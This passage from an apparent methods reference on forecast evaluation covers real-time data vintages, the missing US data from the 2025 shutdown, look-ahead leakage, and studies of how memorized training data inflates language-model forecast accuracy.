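*Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) also separates 2020–2021 from its main evaluation period of 1990–2019. It uses long rolling windows of 360 months (30 years) for forecasts up to 2000 and 492 months (41 years) after that. During the pandemic, its proposed shrinkage method generally did worse than competing methods at horizons of one, three and six months, but ranked first at twelve months. That ranking is very weak evidence for the method because the two years contain only two separate twelve-month periods.

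## Evidence from data as they stood at the time

Tests on historical data usually use figures that statisticians have revised several times since the forecast date. Forecasters at the time had earlier versions of those figures and often had none for the latest months. A real-time exercise, which gives the model only the data those forecasters had, takes more work, and many researchers use today's data instead.

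### What a forecaster knew on 12 December 2025

The data cut-off of a forecast is the last period whose data it uses. A model of several variables rarely has a single cut-off, because agencies publish some series within days and others only after months. The table shows the data a US forecaster had on 12 December 2025, a month after the end of a government shutdown that had delayed most releases. The dates for prices and employment come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics notice *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*, and the date for output comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2025), which compiles the national accounts.

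| Series | Latest period available | Next figures due |
|---|---|---|
| Output (real GDP) | April–June | July–September, on 23 December |
| Employment costs | July–September | October–December, on 10 February |
| Consumer prices (CPI) | September | November, on 18 December |
| Consumer spending prices (PCE) | September | Updated July–September, on 23 December |
| Unemployment rate | September | November, on 16 December |
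| Payroll employment | September | October and November, on 16 December |
| Producer prices | September | October and November, on 14 January |
| Treasury yields | 11 December | Next trading day |

Suppose a forecaster has a quarterly VAR of output growth, inflation, unemployment and an interest rate, with third-quarter data for every variable except output growth. Ending all four series in June would discard the third-quarter data on the other three. The forecaster can instead use those data to estimate third-quarter growth. If surprises in growth and inflation have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of −0.4, each point of unexpected inflation lowers expected growth by 0.4 × 1/0.5, or 0.8 points. Inflation half a point above the model's forecast would therefore lower the growth estimate by 0.4 points.

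Two forecasts with the same label can rest on different information. Let two economists use the same autoregression to forecast growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, one on 12 December and the other on 24 December. Both would call the result a current-quarter forecast. The latest growth figure for the earlier forecast is 3.8 per cent, for the second quarter. The later forecast can use the third-quarter figure of 4.3 per cent from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025). With a mean of 2.5 and a coefficient of 0.4, the forecasts are

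12 December: 2.5 + 0.4² × (3.8 − 2.5) = 2.7

24 December: 2.5 + 0.4 × (4.3 − 2.5) = 3.2

The earlier forecast spans two quarters and the later one only one, so the later forecast's expected MSFE is 14 per cent lower. This difference is as large as the survey's advantage over an autoregression between 1985 and 2007, but it comes entirely from the twelve days between the two forecasts. A fair comparison therefore requires the calendar date of each forecast and the cut-off date of each series.

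The latest h-quarter forecast an evaluation can score is made h quarters before the evaluation's cut-off. If the cut-off is the third quarter of 2025, the latest one-quarter forecast dates from the second quarter of 2025 and the latest twelve-quarter forecast from the third quarter of 2022. The scores at the two horizons therefore describe different sets of forecasts, and an improvement to the model in 2023 would not affect the twelve-quarter score. Using the same forecast origins for both horizons would make the scores comparable, but would discard almost three years of recent one-quarter forecasts.

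### Vintages and the archives that hold them

The last outturn is also provisional. A month after its initial estimate, BEA raised third-quarter growth to 4.4 per cent in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026). A data vintage is a dataset exactly as it stood on a given date, and each column below is one vintage of US output growth:

| Quarter | 12 December 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
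|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2025 Q3 | not published | 4.3 | 4.4 |

With more quarters and more dates, the table becomes what Clark and McCracken call a triangular array. A pseudo out-of-sample exercise takes all its numbers from the last column and stops at an earlier row, while a real-time exercise uses the column for the forecast date.

Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built the best-known archive of data vintages for the United States. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes its quarterly snapshots of the main series and gives an example of revisions changing a forecast. In a 2003 article, Croushore and Stark used the archive to check whether well-known empirical results held up in other vintages. The archive is still available as the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. The St. Louis Fed's archive, ALFRED,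 records each published value with its release date, so a researcher can reconstruct the data that were available on any day.

The size and frequency of revisions vary widely between series. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, counted the entries in ALFRED for each month or quarter since 2000. The average was 1.9 for unemployment, 5.0 for the CPI, 10.3 for GDP, 10.7 for the PCE price index and 12.9 for payrolls. (They call these revisions, but the count seems to include the original figure, because a Treasury yield spread that nobody revises has a count of one.)

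Revisions to the CPI come from seasonal adjustment. According to BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026), the unadjusted index is final when released, but every February the agency recalculates the seasonal factors and revises the previous five years of adjusted data. Their effect on annual inflation is small. Agyekum and Obese found that the difference between the first and latest figures had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

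### A real-time exercise step by step

A real-time exercise repeats the same routine for every forecast:

1. Fix a calendar date, such as the fifteenth of the middle month of the quarter.
2. For every series and every past period, take the latest value published on or before that date.
3. Calculate growth rates, gaps and any other transformations from that vintage alone.
4. Choose the lags and the strength of shrinkage, and estimate the coefficients, on the same data.
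5. Forecast from wherever each series ends, and store the result.
6. Move to the next date and start again from step 2 with a new vintage.
7. Score the stored forecasts against a type of outturn chosen in advance.

An archive of vintages is enough to carry out step 2, but later information can still enter the evaluation in other ways. The simplest mistake is to ignore publication lags and treat a quarter's output as known on the quarter's last day. Hindsight in the choice of variables is harder to remove. A researcher may add a measure of credit conditions to a model for 2007 because of what happened later, even if every number comes from a 2007 vintage. Pretrained models carry a similar risk because their training material may describe the period being forecast.

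Transformations leak future information into a forecast when they use the whole sample. Examples are subtracting a mean that includes later years, using a later seasonal adjustment, or deciding from the full history whether to difference a series. Trend filters are especially risky. Suppose growth is 3 per cent for three quarters and then −4 per cent for two. A five-quarter average centred on the third quarter gives a trend of 0.2, so growth appears to be 2.8 points above trend just before the recession. This gap is positive only because the average includes the later fall, so it gives a model advance information about the recession. An average of the first three quarters, the only data a forecaster would have had, gives a gap of zero. Running the filter separately on each vintage prevents this leak, although later data will often change the latest trend estimates.

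Direct forecasts can also let future data into the training sample, because each training row pairs predictors with a later outcome. For a forecast of inflation twelve months ahead from December 2020, the last usable row pairs predictors from December 2019 with inflation in December 2020, or is earlier still if the researcher allows for publication lags. A program that trains on every row dated before December 2020 will include the row for November 2020, whose outcome is inflation in November 2021.

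Growth rates calculated from genuine vintages can still be wrong if the base year changes between vintages. Suppose prices rise by 2 per cent over a year, and statisticians rescale the index during that year so that the old level of 110 becomes 100. The new index is 102. Comparing it with the 110 first published for the previous year gives inflation of −7 per cent. Calculating each growth rate within a single vintage avoids this error.

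### Which published value to score against

When an agency revises its data, economists can score a forecast against the first release, a later release or the latest value. Tom Stark's survey comparison for 1985–2007, which Shin and Schor recomputed, shows how much this choice matters for forecasts of US output growth in the current quarter. The survey's RMSE was 1.40 against first releases and 1.69 against the values published one quarter later, so its MSFE was 46 per cent higher against the later values.

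| | First release | One quarter later |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored | 90 | 91 |
| Survey RMSE | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| Ratio to no-change RMSE | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Ratio to autoregression RMSE | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| p-value against autoregression | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The survey's lead over the autoregression shrinks from 19 to 12 per cent and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Four quarters ahead, the choice of outturn matters less for the comparison. The survey's RMSE rises from 1.76 to 1.95, but the ratio of its RMSE to the autoregression's hardly changes.

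The error against the later value is the error against the first release plus the revision. If revisions were unrelated to the forecast errors, they would raise every forecaster's MSFE by the same amount. The ratios imply that the current-quarter MSFE is higher against the later value by about 0.9 for the survey, 0.7 for the autoregression and 0.5 for the no-change forecast. The extra quarter in the later column may explain part of why these increases differ. Another likely reason is that professional forecasters follow the same incomplete monthly data that the agency uses for its first estimate, and so predict some of the errors in that estimate as well as the growth itself.

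The best outturn to use depends on the purpose of the forecast. A trader predicting the announcement should use the first release. A central bank assessing the state of the economy has more reason to use a later release, which rests on fuller data. The latest values rest on the most data, but they also reflect changes in definition that no forecaster could have expected. They are also uneven across dates, because statisticians have revised output for 1985 many times and output for last quarter perhaps once.

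First releases can differ in timing and in how much data they use. BEA cancelled the estimate of third-quarter growth due in October 2025 and published an initial estimate in December that replaced the usual first and second estimates. This first release was therefore about two months late and drew on more data than a normal one.

### Machine learning and the Phillips curve on real-time data

Agyekum and Obese asked whether the reported advantage of machine learning in forecasting inflation depends on revised data. They forecast annual US CPI inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, using data from 2000 to 2026. Four of their eight methods are traditional: a no-change forecast, an autoregression, a Phillips curve that adds the gap between unemployment and its five-year average, and a least-squares regression on nine predictors. The other four use the same nine predictors:

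- a random forest, which averages many decision trees
- gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors
- an elastic net, which is a regression with shrinkage
- support vector regression, which fits a flexible curve and ignores small errors

They re-estimated every model each month on an expanding window, once with real-time predictors and once with revised ones. This produced 204 to 208 forecasts per horizon. They scored both versions against final values, so the comparison isolates the effect of the input data. The table gives the results at the 12-month horizon.

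| Method | RMSE, real-time data | Rank | RMSE, revised data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.30 | 1 | 1.45 | 1 |
| Support vector regression | 1.68 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Random forest | 1.91 | 3 | 1.80 | 5 |
| Phillips curve | 1.94 | 4 | 1.94 | 6 |
| Elastic net | 2.00 | 5 | 1.77 | 3 |
| Autoregression | 2.01 | 6 | 2.01 | 7 |
| No change | 2.14 | 7 | 2.14 | 8 |
| Nine-variable regression | 2.17 | 8 | 1.78 | 4 |

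The best method is the same in both columns, but the ranking of the others changes. The nine-variable regression is fourth on revised data and last on real-time data. On revised data, all four machine learning methods beat the Phillips curve at both 6 and 12 months. On real-time data, only two do at 6 months and three at 12. At 3 months, the ranking is almost the same on both types of data, and the no-change forecast has the lowest error.

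Agyekum and Obese conclude that the advantage of machine learning, where it exists, largely survives the move to real-time data. They stress that the differences between the two versions are not statistically significant. This provides little reassurance, because the nine-variable regression's MSFE at 12 months was 49 per cent higher on real-time data and even that difference had a p-value of 0.32. One test statistic was absurdly large, at about 394,000 for support vector regression at 12 months. Agyekum and Obese attribute it to nearly identical errors, which would leave almost no variance in the denominator. A negative variance estimate, the problem that Harvey and colleagues found at long horizons, would have the same effect if the program replaced it with a tiny positive number.

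The strongest result, that of gradient boosting, also needs checking, because its RMSE rose only from 0.87 to 0.91 between 3 and 6 months, while that of the no-change forecast rose from 0.81 to 1.29. Forecast errors normally grow much more than gradient boosting's did when the horizon doubles. The description of the design does not make clear whether the training pairs stopped h months before each origin. If they did not, a flexible model could have learned from outcomes that were still in the future, which would help it most at long horizons. Gradient boosting's lead over the Phillips curve had a p-value of 0.10 at 6 months and 0.22 at 12.

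The real-time predictors may also include growth rates that mix base years. Agyekum and Obese report that revisions to annual PCE inflation had a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, and that one revision to annual GDP growth was 15.1 points. These figures are far too large for ordinary revisions to growth rates. A change of base year would explain both their size and the signs of the average revisions, which are positive for PCE inflation and negative for GDP growth. Rebasing to a later year lowers a price index and raises real output, so a growth rate that mixes the old and new bases is too low for prices and too high for output.

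If the same mixed series entered the models, they could account for much of the nine-variable regression's poor real-time record. They could also explain why PCE inflation moved the random forest's 3-month forecasts by 0.78 points on average with revised data but by only 0.04 with real-time data. With real-time data, the model relied on current CPI inflation instead. Agyekum and Obese conclude that the importance of PCE inflation is largely a product of hindsight, but a model would also learn to ignore a series that contained artificial jumps.

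The evidence is firmer for the no-change forecast, the autoregression and the Phillips curve, which use only the CPI and unemployment. Their RMSEs differed by less than 0.01 between the two versions at every horizon. For variables that statisticians hardly revise, a test on today's data is a good substitute for a real-time test.

### The values missing from autumn 2025

Some US figures for October 2025 will never be available, because government staff could not carry out two of the main surveys for that month during the shutdown from 1 October to 12 November. A real-time exercise normally depends on every figure becoming available eventually.

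| Series | October 2025 |
|---|---|
| CPI, all items and most components | BLS never collected the prices and published no index |
| Unemployment rate | BLS never collected the household survey |
| Payroll employment | Collected, for release with November's figures |
| Producer prices | Collected late, for release with November's figures |
| PCE price index | BEA estimated it from the September and November CPIs |

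BLS stated in its notices that it would not collect the missing prices or household survey data retroactively. In November 2026, it could not publish annual CPI inflation for October 2026 because there was no October 2025 index to compare it with.

The gap also distorted figures that BLS did publish. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that to calculate November's index, the agency carried September's prices forward into October. BLS collects each rent only twice a year, so for October's group of homes it carried forward the rents from April. This amounted to assuming that rents had not changed, and it left the rent index too low until BLS surveyed the same homes again in April 2026.

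Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of BLS later estimated the size of the error by filling the October gap in other ways. In March 2026, published annual rent inflation was 2.56 per cent, while their alternatives gave 2.81 to 3.11 per cent. For the larger component that measures homeowners' housing costs, the shortfall was about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Given the weights of these components, annual CPI inflation was probably 0.1 to 0.2 points too low from November 2025 to March 2026. The levels converged again in April 2026, when the published rent index rose 0.49 per cent, compared with 0.23 per cent in the version that interpolated October. A model estimated on the published figures will be fitted to a dip and a rebound that came from the survey and not from rents.

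### Running and scoring a model across the gap

The simplest way to run a monthly model across the gap is to fill it. Official bodies used several methods:

- BLS, for its seasonal adjustment, took the geometric mean of the September and November indexes, which gives both months the same percentage change. BEA did much the same for the PCE price index.
- The US Treasury needed an October index for its inflation-linked bonds. According to Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025), it assumed the average monthly inflation of the previous year.
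- The Cleveland Fed kept its forecasting model running with the model's own October estimates, as set out in Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025). November's inflation then followed from the published November index.

Suppose prices rose by 0.40 per cent over October and November together. Interpolation gives 0.20 for November. Using the Treasury's figure of 0.25 for October leaves 0.15 for November, and using a model estimate of 0.30 for October leaves 0.10. If half of any difference in November's inflation carries over to the next month, the forecasts for December will differ by up to 0.05 points, or 0.6 points at an annual rate. A real-time forecast dated before 18 December cannot use interpolation, because it requires the November index, which was not published until then.

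A more careful method treats October as unknown and estimates it inside the model, along with its uncertainty. Take a monthly series measured as a gap from its mean, with a coefficient of b on the previous month. If both neighbouring months are known, the best estimate of the missing month is

b × (previous month + next month) / (1 + b²)

Suppose the autoregressive coefficient b is 0.9 and unemployment is 0.4 points above its mean in September and 0.6 points above it in November. Before November's figure arrives, the estimate for October is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36 points above the mean, with a standard error equal to the size of a typical monthly surprise. Once November's figure is available, the estimate rises to 0.50 and the standard error falls to 0.74 times that size. A VAR can do better because it also uses the series that BLS did collect for October, such as payrolls, which contain information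 about unemployment in the same month.

Dropping the affected months is safe but loses many observations. In a monthly VAR with twelve lags that uses one-month inflation rates, the October and November rates are both missing, and at least one of them appears in fourteen consecutive rows of the estimation data. A quarterly model loses much less. Inflation from September to December can be calculated without the October index, although the rent error still affects it, and the quarter's average unemployment rate can be calculated from two months.

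Scoring needs different rules, because an imputed value is not an outturn. A forecast of no change in rents would have no error against BLS's carried-forward October figure, and neither would the Cleveland Fed's model if scored against its own estimate. For the CPI, it is better to score the change from September to November, which is known for most components. The forecaster compounds the two monthly forecasts and compares the result with the published change. For rents, using the change from September 2025 to April 2026 avoids most of the carry-forward error.

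Unemployment in October has no outturn, so the economist should drop every model's forecast of it from the comparison. The economist can still compute a joint density score for the other variables by leaving unemployment out of both the error vector and the covariance matrix.

Coroneo and Iacone replaced missing errors with zeros where survey data had gaps. This keeps the sample size intact but treats the forecasts as equally accurate in the missing periods, which the data don't show. With one month missing from a year of forecasts, the zero would reduce the average loss differential by 8 per cent.

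## Evidence from forecasts made after a model's knowledge cut-off

In a real-time exercise, the economist controls all the information that shapes a VAR's forecast, because the coefficients are estimated only from the data vintage for that date. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has already been trained on text up to a date called its knowledge cut-off. If that text includes the inflation rate for 2015, the model's forecast for 2015 is not out of sample, even if the economist gives it only data up to 2014.

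### Skill or recall

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) treats this as a problem of identification, meaning whether the quantity of interest can ever be determined from the available observations. The economist wants a forecast from a model trained only on material from before the forecast date, but the only forecast available comes from a model trained on everything up to the cut-off.

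Suppose a model is asked whether growth in 2015 would be above or below 2.5 per cent, and it correctly answers "above". A model trained only on material up to 2014 might have given the same answer, which would be evidence of skill. It might also have answered "below", which would mean the first model was right only because its training text contained the outcome. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, since it could be a genuine forecasting error or an imitation of what forecasters thought in 2014.

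Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's output is compatible with every answer the restricted model could have given, whatever instructions accompany the question. An instruction changes the question but not the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Retraining the model to forget later events has the same weakness, because its answers look the same whether it has lost the information or learned not to output it.

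This worst-case result assumes nothing about how the two models are related. An economist might reasonably give some weight to a forecast of a series that the model could not recall in any test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues answer that such tests give only a lower bound on what the model has stored, because a different prompt may bring out more.

They found a great deal of recall in their own tests. They asked GPT-4o (OpenAI's August 2024 version, with a knowledge cut-off of October 2023) for past values of US series, giving it only the series name and the date. The table shows the average absolute errors in percentage points, and how often the answer was on the correct side of a threshold, such as 3 per cent for inflation.

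| Series | Error before cut-off | Error after | Correct side before | Correct side after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 | 96% | 40% |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 | 98% | 47% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 | 99% | 53% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 | 99% | 29% |

Unemployment is published to one decimal place, so an average error of 0.03 means most answers matched the published figure exactly. The columns for the period after the cut-off cover only 17 months, or 6 quarters for GDP. The GDP results for this period are also mixed, because the model got the direction of change right every time.

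A model can make a small error without recalling the data. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the previous two days' closing levels of the S&P 500 share index, its average error was 0.50 per cent for dates before the cut-off and 0.64 per cent for dates after it. Any forecast close to the previous day's level would have done about as well. The direction of change is a better test of recall, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly 81 per cent of the time before the cut-off and 54 per cent after it.

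### Instructions to ignore later data, and masking

Many studies tell the model to ignore what happened later. For each quarter from early 2019 to the third quarter of 2024, the Czech National Bank asked OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2 to assume it was that quarter, with no access to later information, and to forecast Czech inflation for the following year. It compared their RMSEs with those of financial market analysts and its own core model. Most of the actual inflation figures were already public when the developers trained the models, so a low RMSE could reflect recall.

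Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether such instructions work by telling GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asking it for US GDP growth in later quarters. They put the instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), in the user's message, or in both.

| Place of the instruction | Quarters answered | Not answered | Average error | Correct side of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
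| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 98% |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 0.59 | 69% |

The instruction had almost no effect when it appeared only in the system prompt. The model's answers were even more accurate than those for 1990–2010, which had an average error of 0.11, probably because the training text covers recent years more fully. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model mostly declined to answer, and the answers it did give had larger errors. This does not prove that those answers were genuine forecasts, because a model imitating a less informed forecaster would produce the same pattern.

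Masking removes names, dates and numbers from the material to prevent the model from recognising the period it is forecasting. For this to work, knowledge of later events must not affect the model's answer to the masked question. The model must also do better than chance, since otherwise the masking may have removed information a forecaster would need. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of company earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify them. It named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31 per cent of calls by the smallest third of companies. It also gave the correct quarter and year for 93 per cent of Apple's calls.

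Single masked headlines were much harder to identify. GPT-4o correctly named the company in 7.5 per cent of headlines about the largest tenth of companies, compared with 1.4 per cent for random guessing. Macroeconomic data are likely to be closer to the earnings calls in how easily a model can identify them, because a ten-point jump in unemployment in one month identifies April 2020 even in an unlabelled table.

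### Blurred memories of first releases and revisions

Imprecise recall can also spoil a real-time test. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a cut-off of April 2024. They asked it ten times for the value of each series in each quarter and averaged the answers. For the 2010s, the RMSE was 0.07 points for unemployment and 0.15 for annual inflation, but 1.07 for quarterly GDP growth at an annual rate. The GDP answers followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

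Crane and colleagues tested which version of GDP the answers reflected by regressing the answers for 1980–2019 on the first published figure and the fully revised one, with weights that had to sum to one. The weight on the revised figure was 0.59 when they asked for the revised figure and 0.34 when they asked for the first. So if growth was first published as 2 per cent and later revised to 3 per cent, the typical answer to a question about the first figure would be about 2.3 per cent.

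Forecasters at the time did not have that revision, so a language model playing one may start from a better estimate of the current state of the economy than anyone had then, even if it recalls nothing about the quarter it is forecasting. The regression does not establish that the model stored both figures, because a general impression of the quarter, drawn from reports on jobs and spending, would also be correlated with both.

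Crane and colleagues also looked for leakage from later quarters. They asked the model for the first release of GDP growth and told it to use no data for later quarters. They compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, defined as actual growth minus the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The simplest regression showed no relation. After they controlled for current and past growth and the survey forecast, a positive surprise of one point in the next quarter raised the model's answer for the current quarter by about 0.16 points in data from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020. The estimate was close to zero when they included 2020 and extended the sample back to 1960. They call this evidence preliminary.

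A model can also misjudge which data had been published by a given date. For each day over sixty weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked a model for the latest month of data that an agency had published for each of 13 series. On 20 per cent of days, most of the answers for at least one series gave a month whose data had not yet appeared. No single series had this problem on more than 7 per cent of days, but the affected days differed between series, so it would affect a multivariate forecast more often than a forecast of one variable. Telling the model to be less cautious reduced the number of out-of-date answers for the CPI but produced more premature ones.

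Crane and colleagues had the model simulate forecasts one quarter ahead for 1995–2019. Despite this leakage, its RMSEs were plausible, similar to the survey's and often somewhat lower. The researchers attribute this to the model's blurred recall, which lets later information into the forecast but also gives the model a poor record of the past data from which a forecaster would start. An ordinary-looking RMSE is therefore no evidence that a test is free of leakage.

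### Live forecasts of US inflation

A forecast of a figure that does not yet exist cannot come from a model's memory. For *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts from GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when they set up the study in April 2024. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, a program prompted the model to forecast annual US CPI inflation for that month and each of the next twelve. The prompt contained the current date and instructions to use only information available on that date and to list sources. The model had no internet access.

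On 19 and 20 October 2025, Alam and colleagues submitted nearly the same prompt with dates from 1 January 2019 to 30 April 2024. They changed only the sample answer that showed the model the required format, so that it contained no later date. These retrospective answers form the pseudo out-of-sample part of the study. Some of the prompt dates fall after the model's knowledge cut-off, which they took to be April 2023, the date OpenAI gave when it announced the model. OpenAI's documentation gives December 2023, so the date that separates recall from forecasting is uncertain.

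The main comparison uses nowcasts for the current month. Alam and colleagues averaged all of a month's answers into one nowcast and did the same with the Cleveland Fed's daily nowcasts, which served as the benchmark. They scored both against the CPI as published in August 2025.

| | Jan 2019 to Apr 2023 | May 2023 to Apr 2024 | May 2024 to Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of forecast | Retrospective, before cut-off | Retrospective, after cut-off | Live |
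| MSFE, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| MSFE, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Ratio | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed | 18% | 8% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's MSFE was lowest in the live period, but only because inflation had become much steadier. The ratio of its MSFE to the Cleveland Fed's was more than three times as high in the live period as before the cut-off. The ratio was highest in the middle period, when the outturns were already public but probably too recent to be in the training text. Relative accuracy therefore began to deteriorate at the knowledge cut-off, before live forecasting started. This suggests that retrospective questions about months after the cut-off can be a fair test if the cut-off is known and the model cannot search the internet.

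The ratios exaggerate the change somewhat, because they divide by very small numbers. The difference between the two MSFEs, which a Diebold-Mariano test would use, was 0.12 before the cut-off and 0.07 in the live period. The results for direction are more convincing. GPT-4 Turbo got the direction of change wrong in 7 of the 13 live months for which it could be scored, about as often as random guessing would. If its error rate had still been 24 per cent and the months were independent, the probability of seven or more misses would have been about 2 per cent. The Cleveland Fed's error rate hardly changed, so the direction of inflation had probably not become harder to predict.

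The longer forecasts showed the same break. Before the cut-off, the model forecast a rise when inflation was low in 2020 and a fall when it was high in 2021 and 2022, much as a stationary VAR would. In the live period, its forecasts started from about the same level and followed nearly parallel paths, regardless of the month. They were not responding to new data, though a chart of a few of them could suggest that the model had a stable estimate of trend inflation.

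Alam and colleagues also found what looks like direct leakage in the retrospective answers dated May 2021 for inflation in May 2022. Inflation had not exceeded 5 per cent in the previous ten years, yet 17.5 per cent of the answers were exactly 8.6 per cent, close to the actual rate of 8.53 per cent.

The live results are strong evidence against relying on tests from a model's training years, but weaker evidence about how well a language model can forecast. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and no data in the prompt, so its information ended in 2023. Its "nowcast" for June 2025 was in effect a forecast made 18 to 26 months ahead, while the Cleveland Fed's model had the latest price data. Some of the gap in accuracy is therefore due to this difference in information. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten web search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but were not necessarily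 more accurate. They did not report a test with the recent CPI figures in the prompt.

All the language models in these studies date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since released far more capable ones, so the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo is a poor guide to that of current models. The identification problem applies equally to current models, and a model that has memorized more of its training text could look even better in a test on past data.

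### Waiting for outturns, or training on dated text

The safest remedy is to score only forecasts for periods after the cut-off, but this leaves few observations. If a model's cut-off is the end of September 2023 and outturns run to the third quarter of 2026, there are twelve quarters to score. At a horizon of four quarters, these provide nine forecasts, only three of which do not overlap. Prompting the model more often does not help much. Alam and colleagues' program ran for 414 days, long enough for almost 10,000 hourly prompts, but these covered only 14 monthly nowcasts.

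Some researchers rely mainly on the long sample from before the cut-off and use the few later observations as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check has little power. Suppose a model gets the direction of inflation right 80 per cent of the time before its cut-off, partly through recall, but would be right only 60 per cent of the time without recall. With ten independent months after the cut-off, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the drop only if the model got five or fewer right, which would happen 37 per cent of the time. A later sample large enough to be informative should be the main evidence.

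A developer may also withdraw a model before three years of quarterly outturns exist to test its forecasts, and combining the results of successive versions would not measure the accuracy of any one model. Recall may also become less accurate before the stated cut-off. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall errors roughly doubled over the final year for most series, perhaps because books and articles about those months did not exist yet. An economist who wants to test forecasting skill should therefore include the latest data in the prompt.

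Another remedy is to train a separate language model for each date, using only text from before it. This would allow decades of forecasts without the model recalling the outcomes, provided the text is correctly dated and nobody edited it later. The drawback is lower capability, since existing models of this kind are much smaller than commercial ones, as Crane and colleagues note. Their results would be evidence only about those models, and poor results could be due to their size. Alam and colleagues leave open how well the approach would work for macroeconomic series, which have much less data than share prices.

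### Pretrained time-series models

Some pretrained models, such as Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai and Amazon's Chronos, learn from large collections of time series instead of text. They can then forecast a new series without further estimation. This avoids the problem of remembered news reports, but the training collections may include the series being forecast, or others that moved with it. Alam and colleagues warn that users who don't know which periods the training data cover may run a pseudo out-of-sample test without realising it.

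Training on synthetic data removes this risk. The developer simulates many artificial series from equations with random coefficients, and trains the model to predict how each one continues. The two-variable VAR from the start of this reference could generate such series if its coefficients were redrawn each time. Since the artificial series contain no real data, the model has no outturns to recall, and the economist can test it on decades of data vintages. Some hindsight can remain in the design, because a developer who knows about 2008 and 2020 may simulate more crises than one working in 1999 would have.

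MACROCAST combines synthetic pretraining with vintage data. In a test covering 1999 to 2024, it was more accurate than an autoregression in about 80 per cent of the combinations of series and forecast horizon. This test period is far longer than any available for a commercial language model, but the results are not independent, because a single recession affects many series at every horizon. The percentage also does not measure the size of the gains. A model that was 1 per cent better in 80 per cent of combinations and 10 per cent worse in the rest would be less accurate on average.

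Beating a Bayesian VAR would be better evidence that pretraining improves forecasts. A comparison with Chronos-2, a later version of Amazon's model, shows how a general-purpose pretrained model performs on the same task, but it would be biased in Chronos-2's favour if that model's training data overlapped with the evaluation period.

### A live comparison at the Czech National Bank

A machine learning model without pretraining has no knowledge cut-off, but a live test still prevents hindsight from influencing its design. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports such a test from a speech by the governor of the Czech National Bank. The average error for quarterly GDP growth was 0.22 percentage points for the bank's model and 0.21 for its economists. These figures come from live forecasts made since 2023, with the model and the economists using the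 same data on the same day. The bank's earlier experiment with o1 and Grok 2 was not live.

The model is a random forest of 1,000 simple models. It uses dozens of indicators that are available before official GDP, including weekly figures on electricity consumption and lorry traffic. Nobody adjusts its output. The economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement. If those models included the random forest, the two sets of forecasts were not independent, and the economists' record may partly reflect that of the random forest.

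The comparison could have covered at most 15 quarters by the time of the speech in November 2026. That is too few to establish that the automatic nowcast and the economists' nowcast are equally accurate, or to support the governor's prediction that the machine will soon be better. Still, the automatic nowcast came close to the economists' over several years of actual use, when it could not have recalled the outcomes. The test covers only current-quarter GDP, where early indicators help most, so it is not evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

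## Evidence from published forecasts that accuracy changes over time

Records of institutional and survey forecasts go back about half a century. Forecasters recorded their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so hindsight cannot have affected them. Anyone who picks a forecast by its track record assumes that forecasters who did well in one decade also do well in the next, and the records are long enough to check this.

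### Inflation and growth forecasts since 1970

Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares two sets of US inflation forecasts, both made two quarters ahead. One is from the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepared for policy meetings and which the Fed publishes five years later. The other is from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both ran too low in the 1970s, when unforeseeable oil price rises kept pushing inflation up, and both ran too high for two decades after 1980. (The date of the switch is approximate, since a later passage in the article counts the 1980s among the years when forecasts were too low.)

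Past errors were therefore a poor guide to future ones. In 1980, most forecasts from the previous ten years had been too low, but raising the next forecasts to compensate would have made them worse.

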